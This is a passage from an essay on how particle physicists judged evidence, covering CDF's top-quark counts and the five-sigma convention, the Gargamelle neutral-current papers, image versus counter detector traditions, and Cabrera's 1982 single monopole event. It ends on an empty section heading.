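In 1994 all three of CDF's counts were above the expected background, though none was convincing alone:

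| Count | Observed | Expected background | Probability from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with two leptons | 2 | 0.56 | 12% |
| Vertex tags | 6 | 2.3 | 3.2% |
| Soft-lepton tags | 7 | 3.1 | 3.8% |

The 12% is slightly higher than the 11% from the simple formula because CDF allowed for uncertainty in the background. The combined probability was 0.26%, or 2.8 sigma.

Some of the data counted against the top quark. Top quarks decay into W bosons but not the related Z bosons, so events with a Z boson and three or more jets should have shown no excess. CDF expected 0.64 tagged events of this kind and found two. By the Poisson formula, two or more would occur about 14% of the time, so the result was not alarming, but it might have meant that CDF had missed a source of background. The rival D0 collaboration, also at Fermilab, had only a 1.5-sigma excess that year.

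CDF argued for months about how to describe the result. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book on the search, the optimists wanted "Discovery" in the title and the sceptics wanted "Search". They compromised on "Evidence", and the paper concluded that the data did not firmly establish the top quark.

### Events or tags

Members of CDF also argued about whether to count events or tags. Counting events gave a total of 12, two with two leptons and ten with tags. Three of the ten had both a vertex tag and a soft-lepton tag, so counting each tag separately raised the total to 15.

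Abe and colleagues counted tags because an event with both tags was about six times more likely to contain real bottom or charm quarks than to be a fake, so it deserved more weight. However, two tags in one event are not independent, which violates an assumption of the Poisson formula.

Counting tags gave a noticeably stronger result than counting events would have. The three expected backgrounds add up to about 6. By a rough calculation, background alone would give 12 or more events about 2% of the time (about 2 sigma), but 15 or more independent counts only about 0.14% of the time (3 sigma). CDF's published figure of 0.26% came from simulations that allowed for the link between the two kinds of tag, which made counting tags defensible.

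### Observation in 1995

By early 1995 CDF had about three and a half times as much data, including the data behind the 1994 paper. It also had a new vertex detector and a better method of finding vertices, which together nearly doubled the share of top events that got a vertex tag. Abe, Akimoto and colleagues, in *Observation of Top Quark Production in p̄p Collisions*, report the new counts:

| Count | Observed | Expected background | Probability from background alone |
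|---|---|---|---|
| Events with two leptons | 6 | 1.3 | 0.3% |
| Vertex tags | 27 | 6.7 | 0.002% |
| Soft-lepton tags | 23 | 15.4 | 6% |

Together these gave a probability of one in a million, or 4.8 sigma. The physicists also reconstructed a mass for each suitable event, and the masses formed a peak that background alone would have matched only 2% of the time. Including this raised the significance to 5.0 sigma. The excess in Z events had disappeared, with two tags against an expected 1.5. D0 submitted its own paper the same day, reporting 17 events against an expected background of 3.8, or 4.6 sigma.

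About 7 of CDF's 27 vertex tags were probably background, and no one could say which. Bothe and Kolhörster had the same problem with their accidental coincidences. CDF and D0 both had some striking single events. By 1992 CDF had one with an electron, four jets and two vertex tags, which gave a top mass of 175 ± 10 GeV if it was a top pair. Grannis, who helped to lead D0, calls such events "tantalizing", but neither collaboration claimed a discovery from them.

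### Looking in many places

An improbable result is less impressive if physicists have looked for one in many places. If a graph has 100 independent points, each with a 1% chance of showing a large upward fluctuation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Particle physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect.

False signals became a practical problem in the 1960s, when physicists searched for new particles by plotting the number of events at each mass and looking for bumps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they raised their informal threshold from three sigma to four when someone pointed out how many graphs they were plotting each year. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) cites the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld's estimate that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, background alone would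 produce about 135 bumps of three sigma a year, about 3 of four sigma, and one of five sigma about every 35 years. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) quotes Rosenfeld's 1968 advice that a bump below about five sigma "calls only for a repeat of the experiment".

Five sigma became a general convention only later. Staley, in *On the Five Sigma Standard in Particle Physics*, cites research by the historian Allan Franklin that traces it to the mid-1990s and the top quark. Grannis also thinks the top quark papers were the basis for the present rule of three sigma for "evidence" and five for "observation", and notes that none of them quite met it. (CDF's 5.0 sigma is a rounded figure and includes the masses as well as the counts.)

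Physicists can instead correct for the number of places they searched, but they have to decide which places to count. When two collaborations at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, announced the Higgs boson in 2012, each gave corrected figures for a wide and a narrow range of masses. Staley points out that CMS's wide range was smaller than ATLAS's narrow one. A high fixed threshold avoids arguments over what to count, but it is crude because it requires the same number of sigma for a search in one place as for a search in thousands.

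ATLAS and CMS later both saw more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass of around 750 GeV, at 3.9 sigma in ATLAS and 3.4 sigma in CMS. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) reports that the excess disappeared when they took more data. Agreement between the two detectors had made the excess look more convincing than either result alone, but each collaboration was searching many masses and many kinds of event, which made a chance excess more likely.

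Five sigma offers much less protection against mistakes in the analysis. In 2004 the H1 collaboration in Germany reported 6.2-sigma evidence for a new particle made of five quarks, but physicists later judged the claim to be wrong. If an experimenter underestimates the uncertainty in the background by a factor of three, an apparent six-sigma excess may really be only two sigma.

### Choosing the rules after seeing the data

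Selection rules can also mislead if physicists adjust them while watching the count, a practice they call "tuning on the signal". Suppose a physicist tries several minimum momenta for the soft leptons and keeps the one that gives the largest excess. The published probability will be too small, because it assumes that the rule was fixed in advance. Rosenfeld had seen a similar problem with bumps, where "a little enthusiasm" was enough to turn a fluctuation of two or three sigma into one of four or five.

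If the physicist tried ten independent rules, each with a 3.8% chance of producing a large enough excess, the chance that at least one would do so would be 32%. In practice the rules overlap, because most events pass several of them, and nobody knows how many more the physicist would have tried if the first few had failed. Staley (2004), in *The Evidence for the Top Quark*, argues that the real objection to tuning is that no one can calculate how often the whole procedure would give a false result, even though the rules may be sensible.

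Some members of CDF suspected that bias of this kind had made the 1994 result look stronger than it was, and the dispute centred on the soft-lepton tags. Later data did not settle whether anyone had tuned the rules. The soft-lepton excess only doubled, from about 4 to about 8, with three and a half times as much data, but the uncertainties are large enough for chance to explain the shortfall.

The case for the top quark did not depend on those tags. Using only the vertex tags and two-lepton events, Abe and colleagues calculated that background would produce such an excess with a probability of 1.5 in a million. They also applied the 1994 rules for vertex tags to the full data and found 24 tags, against 8.8 expected from background. Subtracting the tags counted in 1994 leaves 18 in the new data, against about 6.5 expected. Ignoring the uncertainty in the background, that is an excess of about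 3.6 sigma, under rules CDF had published before it collected most of those events.

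## Two proofs in one experiment: neutral currents in 1973 and the later hybrid detectors

In September 1973 a European collaboration at CERN published two papers in the same issue of a journal, both offering evidence for weak neutral currents. One relied on a single photograph of an electron and the other on a count of 166 events. All the photographs came from one bubble chamber, Gargamelle, so the two kinds of argument can be compared on the same hardware.

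### What Gargamelle could show

The weak force acts through a charged current when particles exchange a W boson, which has an electric charge, and through a neutral current when they exchange a Z boson, which has none (Pullia and Vialle, *Weak Neutral Currents Discovery*, 2010). CERN's beam consisted mainly of muon neutrinos. A muon neutrino that exchanges a W turns into a muon, which leaves a track. One that exchanges a Z remains a neutrino and leaves no track, so the only sign of a neutral current is the recoil of whatever the neutrino hit.

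In the 1960s most physicists thought neutral currents did not exist. Kaon decays that would have required them were extremely rare, and a 1963 CERN experiment had found that one type of neutral-current collision was at most 3% as common as the matching charged-current type. The accepted figure today is about 12%. In CERN Courier's *Neutral currents* (2003), Donald Perkins, an Oxford physicist who worked on both that experiment and Gargamelle, attributes the 3% to a bookkeeping error. When the Gargamelle collaboration listed its priorities in 1968, neutral currents ranked eighth.

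Interest in neutral currents grew in 1971, after Gerard 't Hooft showed that a theory uniting electromagnetism with the weak force gave finite, definite predictions. The theory required neutral currents, and their strength depended on one unknown number, the Weinberg parameter.

Gargamelle was well suited to the search because it was 4.8 metres long and held freon, a heavy liquid. An electron in freon soon radiates away its energy and curls into an easily recognized spiral. Hadrons, the particles subject to the strong force, usually hit a nucleus before leaving the chamber, while muons usually pass through without a collision. Physicists could therefore tell with some confidence whether an event contained a muon.

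### One electron

Hasert, Faissner and colleagues (1973), in *Search for Elastic Muon-Neutrino Electron Scattering*, looked for neutrinos that had struck an electron in the liquid freon and knocked it forward. Such an event should show a lone electron starting in the middle of the liquid. They required the electron to have an energy above 300 MeV and a direction within 5 degrees of the beam. They went through 735,000 pictures twice and found one event, an electron of 385 ± 100 MeV at about 1.4 degrees to the beam.

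An ordinary charged-current interaction could produce a similar picture. Slightly under 1% of the beam was electron neutrinos, which can hit a neutron and produce an electron and a proton. If the proton is too slow to see, or the nucleus absorbs it, the electron appears alone.

To find out how often this happens, Hasert and colleagues studied the equivalent process with muons. Among 450 muon events, 3 had no visible proton and a muon within 5 degrees of the beam. Scanners found only about half of all lone muons, so the true number was nearer 6, or 1.3%. From this share and the number of electron neutrinos, they expected 0.3 ± 0.2 background events in the film taken with a neutrino beam. The electron was found in the film taken with an antineutrino beam, where they expected only 0.03 ± 0.02 background events because electron neutrinos were ten times rarer.

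By the Poisson formula, a background of 0.03 produces at least one event about 3% of the time, which is less than two sigma. Even that figure treats the antineutrino film as a separate search. The expected background in both films together is 0.33, which would produce at least one event about 28% of the time. But the collaboration had a good reason to separate the films, since it had preferred the antineutrino film for this search because of its low background.

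Perkins saw the photograph at New Year 1973, when the team had scanned only about 100,000 pictures and expected less than 0.01 background events in them. He was convinced that neutral currents existed. He writes that he would have been "less sanguine" if he had known that 14 times as much film would yield only two more such electrons. *Evidence for the leptonic neutral current reaction* (1976) gives the final background for the three events as 0.44 ± 0.13, and the probability that background produced all three as 1%. Much stronger evidence came when CERN moved Gargamelle to a more powerful accelerator. In *Muon Neutrino*, Carnesecchi reports ten isolated electrons against an expected background of 0.2 ± 0.2.

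### Events without a muon

A search for neutrino collisions with protons and neutrons promised many more events, because these collisions are more than a hundred times as common as collisions with electrons. But physicists could not tell from a single photograph what had caused an event. Neutrinos also hit the magnet and shielding around the chamber and knocked out neutrons, which leave no track. When a neutron enters the freon and hits a nucleus, it produces a spray of hadrons without a muon, just as a neutral current does. Physicists first classified many of the neutral-current photographs as neutron events.

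Hasert, Kabe and colleagues (1973), in *Observation of Neutrino-Like Interactions Without Muon or Electron*, accepted only events with more than 1 GeV of visible hadron energy, because most neutrons had less. They counted an event as a charged current if any track could have been a muon. They applied the same energy rule to the hadrons in charged-current events to compare the two groups fairly.

| | Neutrino film | Antineutrino film |
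|---|---|---|
| Events without a muon | 102 | 64 |
| Events with a muon | 428 | 148 |
| Events with a muon and a visible neutron collision | 15 | 12 |

Their first argument was based on where the events occurred. Almost all neutrinos pass through the whole chamber without colliding, so the few collisions should be spread evenly along it. Neutrons typically hit something within about 75 centimetres, so neutron events should be common near the entrance and quickly become rarer further in. The events without a muon were spread along the chamber in the same way as those with one.

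Haidt (2023), a member of the collaboration, recalls that at a meeting in March 1973 the distributions seemed to promise a discovery, until two objections dampened the excitement. First, a fast neutron can knock out further neutrons, and this cascade reaches much deeper than a single neutron would. Second, the beam was wider than the chamber, so neutrinos produced neutrons in the material all along the chamber's sides. Neutron events might therefore also be spread fairly evenly, and the physicists had to estimate how many there were.

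For this they used the 27 events in the last row of the table, where the photograph shows both the neutrino collision and a later collision by a neutron it released. Perkins gives a simple version of the calculation, with distances in grams per square centimetre, which accounts for the material's density. Neutrons that enter the chamber come mostly from the last 300 units of shielding. Neutrons with a visible origin can start anywhere in the chamber's 600 units, less the 135 that a neutron typically travels before it hits something. The ratio of unseen to visible origins is therefore about 300/(600 − 135), or 0.65. A computer simulation gave 0.7, and multiplying this by the 27 events gives about 19 neutron events among the 166.

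For neutrons to explain all 166 events, their cascades would have had to reach more than ten times the normal interaction length, but the best estimate was 2.5 times. Late in 1973 the collaboration tested this part of the argument by firing protons into Gargamelle. Haidt (2018) shows an event in which a 7 GeV proton set off a cascade whose reach the physicists could measure directly.

The two papers agreed with each other as far as they could. The electron search allowed a Weinberg parameter between 0.1 and 0.6, and the muonless events pointed to a value between 0.3 and 0.4. (The accepted value is 0.23.)

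### Who believed which argument

The electron quickly convinced some people. A scanner in Aachen had recorded it as a muon and a photon, but a research student, Franz Hasert, noticed that something was wrong. Galison's *How the first neutral-current experiments ended* describes how the photograph went up the hierarchy to Helmut Faissner, who called it a "Bilderbuch" (picture-book) example and flew to England to show it to Perkins. Faissner also wrote to André Lagarrigue, who had led the building of Gargamelle, and reminded him of once saying that a single distinct electron would settle a different question about neutrinos. Lagarrigue replied that the Aachen group should keep studying the background.

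Paul Musset, Antonino Pullia and André Rousset put most of their effort into the muonless events. Some of their supporters relied on the positions of the events and others on the simulations, while many liked a short calculation by Rousset that treated the neutrons as in equilibrium with the neutrino beam. A few were not convinced until they fully understood the neutron cascades. Donald Cundy, who had concentrated on the electron search, still thought the case for the muonless events too weak when the collaboration submitted the paper in July 1973. News that a rival group at Fermilab was close to a result had helped end the debate.

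According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Galison attributes such differences largely to the traditions in which physicists trained. Training cannot be the whole explanation, since both camps worked with bubble-chamber photographs. Cundy and several others had spent years on earlier searches that neutrons had spoiled, so they had a specific reason to distrust the muonless events. Perkins had a theoretical reason to value the electron event. In 1972 he encouraged the search for muonless events, but he told a conference that only collisions with electrons could test the new theory cleanly, because unknown effects of the strong force might suppress the others.

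The count also depended on pictures, which Geiger-Müller counters do not produce. Physicists enlarged the photographs of the candidates and argued over them at meetings, rejecting one because it might contain a muon and another because a track seemed to enter from outside. They could re-examine any of the 166 events, but the photographs could not show which ones neutrons had caused.

Outside the collaboration, the electron photograph had an influence out of proportion to its statistical weight. Galison writes that it appeared in lecture halls, journals and textbooks, and that it convinced many physicists of neutral currents for the first time. He adds that many members of the collaboration did not consider it sufficient evidence. Perkins thought that even three electrons could hardly establish a new process, and that the first one mattered mainly because it encouraged the team to pursue the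 muonless events.

### The reversal at Fermilab

The group at Fermilab used counters and spark chambers. In August 1973 it reported 0.29 ± 0.09 neutral-current events for each charged-current event, in reasonable agreement with Gargamelle. It then rebuilt the detector to catch muons that left at wide angles, and by November the ratio had dropped to 0.05 ± 0.05, consistent with no neutral currents. Many physicists in Europe concluded that Gargamelle was wrong, including one at CERN who eventually lost half his wine cellar in bets against it.

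The mistake was in the new detector, where the first muon chamber stood behind only 30 centimetres of steel, down from 1.25 metres. Hadrons got through the thinner steel, and the group mistook them for muons. It underestimated how often this happened by more than a factor of two, so it classified real neutral currents as charged ones.

David Cline, one of the group's leaders, had trained on bubble chambers and liked to look for what he called "gold-plated" events. In December he told his colleagues that he could not make the signal go away, partly because 5 of 20 candidates, all near the centre of the detector, showed no hint of a wide-angle muon. New measurements of how many hadrons got through the steel also supported the signal, and the group confirmed neutral currents in the spring of 1974. Cline had applied the standards of the image tradition to data from an electronic detector, although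 his spark-chamber pictures were far less detailed than bubble-chamber photographs.

### Mark I and the psi

In *Pure and Hybrid Detectors*, Galison (1997) uses the Mark I detector to show how the two lines of instruments came together. Mark I was at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, where beams of electrons and positrons collided head-on. When a beam hits a fixed target, most of the debris flies forward in a narrow cone, but a head-on collision sends particles in every direction. Physicists therefore needed a detector that surrounded the collision point, as the liquid in a bubble chamber does.

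Mark I consisted of concentric cylindrical spark chambers inside a large magnet. Wires in the chambers recorded the position of each spark, so it needed no camera. Counters selected the collisions to record, and a computer joined the spark positions into curved tracks, which it could draw on a screen.

The evidence for the psi particle, discovered in November 1974, still came from counting. The Mark I team changed the energy of the beams in small steps and counted the collisions that produced hadrons. The rate rose roughly a hundredfold at about 3.1 GeV and fell again a few MeV higher. This peak was so high and narrow that a picture of a single event could have added little to the case for a new particle. A group at Brookhaven found the same particle independently and named it J, so physicists now call it the J/psi.

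Pictures were more useful for showing how particles decayed. A heavier relative of the psi can decay into a psi and two pions, and the psi can then decay into an electron and a positron. In one well-known computer display, the four tracks from such a decay form the Greek letter ψ. Physicists still needed many events to measure how often the decay happened.

Mark I combined the triggers, electronic readout and statistical argument of the logic tradition with the image tradition's nearly complete view of a collision and ability to inspect events one at a time. Martin Perl inspected individual events when he used Mark I to look for the tau, a heavy relative of the electron. Galison notes that Perl referred to his earlier work with bubble chambers and to the golden events of the image tradition.

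Many of the people came from the image tradition as well. As laboratories closed their bubble-chamber groups in the 1970s, the members joined electronic experiments, which adopted the large, hierarchical team structure that bubble chambers had required. Galison compares the electronic teams to a contented python that has swallowed the bubble-chamber groups and still shows their outline.

### The time projection chamber

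David Nygren, a physicist at Berkeley, proposed the time projection chamber in the 1970s. It is a large cylinder of gas with an electric field along its length. A charged particle frees electrons from the gas along its path, and the field pulls them to one end at a steady speed. Wires and small metal pads there record where the electrons arrive, which gives two of the three coordinates of each point where electrons were freed.

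The arrival time gives the third. If electrons drift at speed v and arrive a time t after the collision, they started a distance z from the end:

z = v × t

For example, electrons that drift at 5 centimetres per microsecond and arrive after 10 microseconds have come from 50 centimetres away. A computer combines the points into three-dimensional tracks. The size of the signals also shows how strongly the particle ionized the gas, which helps to identify the particle, much as the density of droplets helped Anderson.

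David Gooding, another contributor to the symposium on Galison's book, says the time projection chamber combined the quality of images with the quantity of data. A physicist could examine one event almost as closely as in a bubble chamber, while a computer measured the same properties in all the others. Mark I's computer had to fill in a particle's path between a limited number of spark chamber layers, but a time projection chamber samples the track at many points in a continuous volume of gas.

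Galison places the full merger in the early 1980s and treats the discovery of the W and Z bosons at CERN in 1983 as its symbol. He considers it the first time that physicists presented an electronic record of a single event to the wider community as sufficient evidence. The case for the W, however, rested on more than one event. Two experiments each found a few events with an energetic electron and no jets, as theory predicted, and obtained masses of 81 ± 5 GeV and about 80 GeV, against a predicted 82 ± 2.4 GeV.

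Physicists also obtained these golden events differently from the older ones. With a bubble chamber, they chose the interesting pictures after the run. In the electronic experiments, a trigger discarded most collisions before anyone could look at them, and the picture of an accepted event depended on the program that turned signals into tracks. Physicists could now find a handful of events among billions of collisions, but they could not go back to the discarded ones to check what they had missed.

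### The hybrid of 1932

Hughes's main example against this chronology is the counter-controlled cloud chamber that Blackett and Occhialini built in Cambridge. They placed Geiger-Müller counters above and below the chamber. When both fired together, a circuit made the gas expand and the camera took a photograph. The ions left by the particle lasted long enough for droplets to form on them after the expansion. Most of the photographs therefore showed a track, whereas a chamber that expanded at random usually missed the particles. But the camera recorded only events that set off both counters, a form of selection that image physicists later criticized in electronic experiments.

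People at the time could see that this combination was new. Hughes quotes a 1933 letter in which C. T. R. Wilson fretted about the "luxuries" of combining a chamber, a counter and a magnetic field. Hughes argues that counters and cloud chambers were mostly complementary before the war, and that Galison exaggerates their early separation so that he can present the time projection chamber as resolving it. But he accepts that the two traditions competed in the 1950s and 1960s.

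Galison describes the barrier between the image and logic traditions as a hurdle in the 1930s and a high wall by the mid-1960s. The barrier was partly physical. A counter cannot trigger a bubble chamber in time, because the tiny hot spots that start the bubbles disappear before the operators can lower the pressure. In 1952 Glaser hoped to build a bubble chamber that would photograph interesting cosmic rays automatically, and according to Galison, physicists still hoped for an electronically triggered one twenty years later.

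Hughes's example therefore weakens the idea that the two traditions stayed apart until the 1970s. The evidence fits better with a period of mixed methods in the 1930s, a separation that hardened when large bubble chambers became dominant, and a second merger in the electronic detectors. The two mergers differed in how they used electronics. Hughes concedes that Blackett and Occhialini may not have used their counters directly to count anything. The counters triggered the photographs, and the physicists still identified the particles from lines of droplets. In the time projection chamber, the electronic signals both selected the event and supplied every point in the picture.

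## Whether a golden event is a statistical argument: the 1982 monopole candidate

In *Golden events and statistics* (1999), Kent Staley challenges Galison's distinction by asking what makes a single event convincing. He writes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that discoveries in both traditions used the same statistical form of argument, even when they rested on one golden event.

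Staley finds "a shared commitment to a statistical form of experimental argument". If so, the image and logic traditions would have much less need for the pidgin-like working language of Galison's trading zone.

In an argument of this form, physicists reject background as an explanation because it would very rarely produce the record they have. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, makes this idea more precise with the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of evidence. On her account, a result supports a hypothesis only if it fits the hypothesis and such a good fit would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false. Neither condition requires many events, and physicists may judge the improbability without a formula.

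### The probability of one event

For a single event, the Poisson formula reduces to a simple expression, where b is again the expected number of background events:

P(at least 1) = 1 − e⁻ᵇ

When the expected background b is far below one, the probability of seeing at least one background event is almost exactly b. Suppose a bubble-chamber group expects 0.001 background events in all its film and finds one event. Background alone would produce such a result about once in 1,000 times, which corresponds to 3.1 sigma. A group using counters that expects 100 background events would need to record about 133 to get an equally improbable result, so one photograph can be as strong statistically as a large excess of counts.

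The strength of each result then depends on how well the physicists know b. If the true background is 10% higher than they think, the probability for the photograph barely changes, from 0.1% to 0.11%. The counter group's probability rises to about 2%, because 133 events are much less surprising against an expected 110.

But the counter group can measure its background. A control run of the same length, with the signal source removed, would give about 100 events and an uncertainty of about 10%, which a longer run would reduce. The bubble-chamber group would need 1,000 times as much film to expect one background event, so it has to calculate b from other processes, as the Gargamelle collaboration did for its single electron. Such a calculation can easily be wrong by much more than 10%. If b is really 0.1, the probability of at least one background event is 9.5%, and the photograph is weak evidence.

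A worse problem is that b includes only the processes someone has thought of. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the group has overlooked a process that produces one such event per run on average. This possibility adds 0.01 × 0.63, or about 0.6%, to the probability of seeing an event without a new particle. That is six times the contribution of the known background, so calculating that background more precisely would hardly help.

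### What a monopole should do to a loop

In 1982, Stanford physicist Blas Cabrera recorded a single event that shows how serious this problem can be. He was looking for a magnetic monopole, a particle with only a north or a south magnetic pole, whereas every known magnet has both.

Dirac proposed monopoles in 1931 to explain why electric charge comes in fixed units. His theory links the smallest magnetic charge, g, to the charge of the electron, e:

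e × g = ħc/2

Here ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light. In 1974 Gerard 't Hooft and Alexander Polyakov independently showed that monopoles also follow from a broad class of modern theories. According to Physics Today's *Cabrera counts flux quanta to find a Dirac monopole* (1982), the popular versions of these theories predicted a monopole mass of about 10¹⁶ GeV, or a hundred-millionth of a gram. Almost none of the earlier searches could have detected a particle that heavy.

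Cabrera looked for monopoles with a loop of superconducting wire, which has no electrical resistance. A monopole passing through the loop starts a current that keeps flowing after the monopole has gone. The size of the current depends on the monopole's magnetic charge and not on its mass, speed or electric charge.

The theory also gives the exact size of the jump. The total magnetic flux from a monopole (roughly, the amount of magnetic field coming out of it) is 4πg. With Dirac's value for g, this equals hc/e. Physicists measure flux in superconductors in units of φ₀ = hc/2e, so a monopole with one Dirac charge carries 2φ₀. Cabrera's loop had four turns of wire, so the expected jump was 4 × 2φ₀, or 8φ₀.

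Cabrera already had all the equipment, as Fryberger recounts in *Magnetic Monopoles*, a 1984 conference talk. The loop was made of niobium and was 5 centimetres across. Superconducting shields reduced the magnetic field around it to about a ten-millionth of the Earth's. A very sensitive magnetometer measured the current in the loop, and a pen recorder plotted it on a strip of paper.

### The signal of 14 February

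At 1:53 p.m. on Sunday 14 February 1982, with nobody in the laboratory, the current in Cabrera's loop jumped and stayed at its new level. He found the jump on the chart an hour and a half later. It matched one Dirac charge to within the 5% measurement uncertainty and was the largest event in the record. By mid-May he had monitored the loop for more than 200 days and found no other candidate.

The record also contained smaller jumps. Physics Today reports 27 sudden changes larger than 0.2φ₀, excluding those from known disturbances such as liquid helium refills. Only six came in the 70% of the running time when the laboratory was empty. Jumps were therefore about eight times as frequent when people were around, which suggests people caused most of them, although not the one on 14 February.

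Cabrera considered several explanations:

- **Electrical disturbances.** Two power cuts had produced no jumps, and neither did a heat gun he ran near the detector to create radio interference.
- **A cosmic ray.** An energetic particle hitting the wire might have stopped it superconducting for a moment, but it would have warmed the wire by only about 0.01 degrees, and the wire needed about 5.
- **An earthquake.** There was no seismic disturbance that day.
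- **A knock.** He hit the detector 25 times with objects such as a screwdriver handle. Two of the blows produced jumps, of up to 6φ₀, but the current overshot and took hours to settle, unlike the clean step on the chart.

The one remaining possibility was that mechanical stress inside the coil had suddenly released and moved the turns of wire relative to each other. A change of only 1% in the coil's inductance, which relates its current to its magnetic flux, could have produced a similar signal.

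Cabrera described the result to a workshop in North Carolina in April. One theorist said that nobody should be convinced by one event, but that this was "about as impressive as one event can be". Cabrera called it "not yet a discovery".

### How improbable was it?

The known causes contributed almost nothing to the expected background, b, but Cabrera could not calculate how often stress in the coil would release on its own. He therefore had no total value for b and could not apply the Poisson formula.

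The match with 8φ₀ somewhat strengthens the case for a monopole, because Dirac's theory had fixed that value in advance. If a false jump were equally likely to have any size up to 10φ₀, it would land within 5% of 8φ₀ (between 7.6φ₀ and 8.4φ₀) about 8% of the time. The match therefore makes an accidental jump roughly 12 times less likely as an explanation, which is useful but far from decisive.

The probability of the event if monopoles exist matters too. Cabrera used the amount of unseen matter in our part of the galaxy to estimate the maximum number of monopoles, and found that at most 1.5 a year might pass through his loop. One event in 200 days would fit that rate well. But the physicist Eugene Parker had pointed out that so many monopoles would drain the energy of the galaxy's magnetic field. His limit on the rate is about 400,000 times lower than Cabrera's estimate, at which a monopole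 would cross the loop only about once in 270,000 years.

If Parker was right, the chance of a monopole passing through the coil on 14 February was about 2 in a million, and even a rare fault in the coil would be a better explanation. But his limit might not have applied. Some theorists suggested that monopoles might be concentrated near the Sun, and Cabrera later argued that very heavy ones would stay in the galaxy and return some of their energy to the magnetic field.

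### What larger detectors found

Cabrera's group built a second detector with three loops at right angles, wound on a glass sphere 10 centimetres across. It could also register monopoles that narrowly missed the loops, which made its effective area almost 50 times that of the first. In Physics Today's *No more Valentines* (1984), Cabrera says the search had expanded almost a hundredfold and the group had "seen nothing comparable". According to the *Report on the Stanford octagonal magnetic monopole detector*, the group shut down the three-loop detector after 1,008 active days without a candidate. Groups led by researchers at IBM and the University of Chicago also built larger detectors.

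The published limits make it possible to estimate how many monopoles these detectors should have found. The Particle Data Group's *Monopole Flux* lists Cabrera's event as a flux of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per square centimetre per second per steradian (a unit of solid angle). If a detector sees nothing, physicists can exclude with 90% confidence any flux that should have given it more than 2.3 events on average, because e⁻²·³ is 0.1. The three-loop detector's limit was 4.4 × 10⁻¹². At the rate of Cabrera's event, it should therefore have recorded this many monopoles:

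2.3 × (6 × 10⁻¹⁰) / (4.4 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 310

By the same calculation, a later IBM detector with a limit of 3.8 × 10⁻¹³ should have recorded about 3,600.

One event gives only a rough estimate of a rate, so the true flux might have been much lower and Cabrera might have been lucky. But if these detectors together were going to see only one monopole, the chance that it would come during his first run equals that run's share of their total exposure (area multiplied by time), or about 1 in 3,900. This calculation leaves out a disputed candidate that a group at Imperial College London reported in 1986.

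Fryberger concluded in 1984 that the new data strongly, but not conclusively, implied that the original signal was "some kind of background". Much larger detectors of other types have since found no monopoles. One of them, MACRO, set a limit below Parker's, but only for monopoles above a certain speed. Searches continue, including one in the South Pole ice described in *Search for Sub-Relativistic Magnetic Monopoles* (2025), but all have "so far come up empty", according to Physics Today's *A new search for magnetic monopoles*.

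### The cause nobody had listed

Two years after the event, Cabrera still did not know what had caused it. Frisch (2018), in *Magnetic monopoles and a cheap detector*, reports that Joe Incandela and his colleagues on the Chicago-led project later found a likely explanation, a flux jump. Superconducting equipment can trap small amounts of magnetic flux, and the trapped flux produces a false signal when it suddenly moves. Physics Today's 1982 account of the causes Cabrera had considered does not mention flux jumps.

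Physicists had made a similar mistake a few years earlier. In 1975 Buford Price and his colleagues reported a monopole with twice the Dirac charge, based on one track through a stack of cosmic-ray detectors. Others soon explained the track as a heavy nucleus that had broken up inside the detectors, and Price's group withdrew the claim.

Staley's 2004 paper distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security. Strength is how strongly the data support a hypothesis if all the assumptions behind the test are true. Security is how well the evidence claim would survive if one of those assumptions failed. Cabrera's event was fairly strong evidence if he had listed every possible cause, but it was very insecure, because one missing cause was enough to undo it.

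A second detector can make a claim more secure, but only if the same fault is unlikely to affect both. Staley gives the example of two particle detectors behind one shield. Even if they work on different principles, an unsuspected kind of radiation that gets through the shield will produce false signals in both at once. He therefore recommends also checking that the detectors do not agree when the particle is absent.

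The monopole groups took such precautions. Cabrera's three loops were at right angles so that a current in one would not produce a current in the others, and a candidate had to show up in at least two. Because an outside disturbance could still affect all three, the group also monitored vibrations and magnetic fields. IBM's detector was a closed box with six detecting surfaces. A monopole would enter through one surface and leave through another, so the group rejected any signal that did not appear in exactly two.

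A detailed enough photograph can provide some of this protection by itself. The encyclopedia's example is Galileo's observations of Jupiter's moons. His primitive telescope might have produced false spots of light, but it was unlikely to produce spots that moved according to Kepler's laws. The omega-minus photograph was convincing for a similar reason, since an unknown background would have had to reproduce the masses of four known particles. Cabrera's chart showed a clean step of the right size, but no other detail he could check.

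### Galison's side

Galison accepts that image physicists could use statistics, but he says this was "by no means necessary for most applications".

Some golden events seem to support him. Anderson ruled out a proton because of the track's length, an argument based on how matter slows particles rather than on how often something happens.

Allan Franklin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article with Slobodan Perovic, takes a position between the two. He would widen Staley's "statistical" to "statistical and/or probabilistic", and he takes Staley to mean that both communities often used the same methods, not that every argument they made was of this kind. The article lists ruling out alternative explanations and using statistics as separate strategies, and adds that no strategy or combination of strategies guarantees a correct result.

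But physicists who rule out alternatives still have to think about probability. Their argument works only if the list of alternatives is complete, and they have to judge how likely that is even though they cannot calculate it. Staley's view therefore holds up as a claim about the logic of evidence, provided that "statistical" covers informal judgements as well as calculated ones. The word then applies to most good experimental arguments, however, so we learn little about how a particular group of physicists worked by calling their argument statistical.

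Galison's historical claim is compatible with Staley's point about logic. Physicists may rely on the same logic and still train on different instruments, look for different kinds of evidence and find different things persuasive. Galison says in his 1999 outline that the physicists' own disputes about when an experiment had shown something were central to his history, and one of his questions was whether they would accept a statistical argument. The disagreements within the Gargamelle collaboration are evidence of differences of this kind. Staley's point does, however, count against the idea that a golden event can be sufficient without any judgement about background.

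The monopole candidate also shows that a single event can influence physicists without convincing them. Fryberger counted the experimental papers on monopoles published each year and found one peak after Price's announcement and another after Cabrera's.

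## The attribution graph of a single prompt

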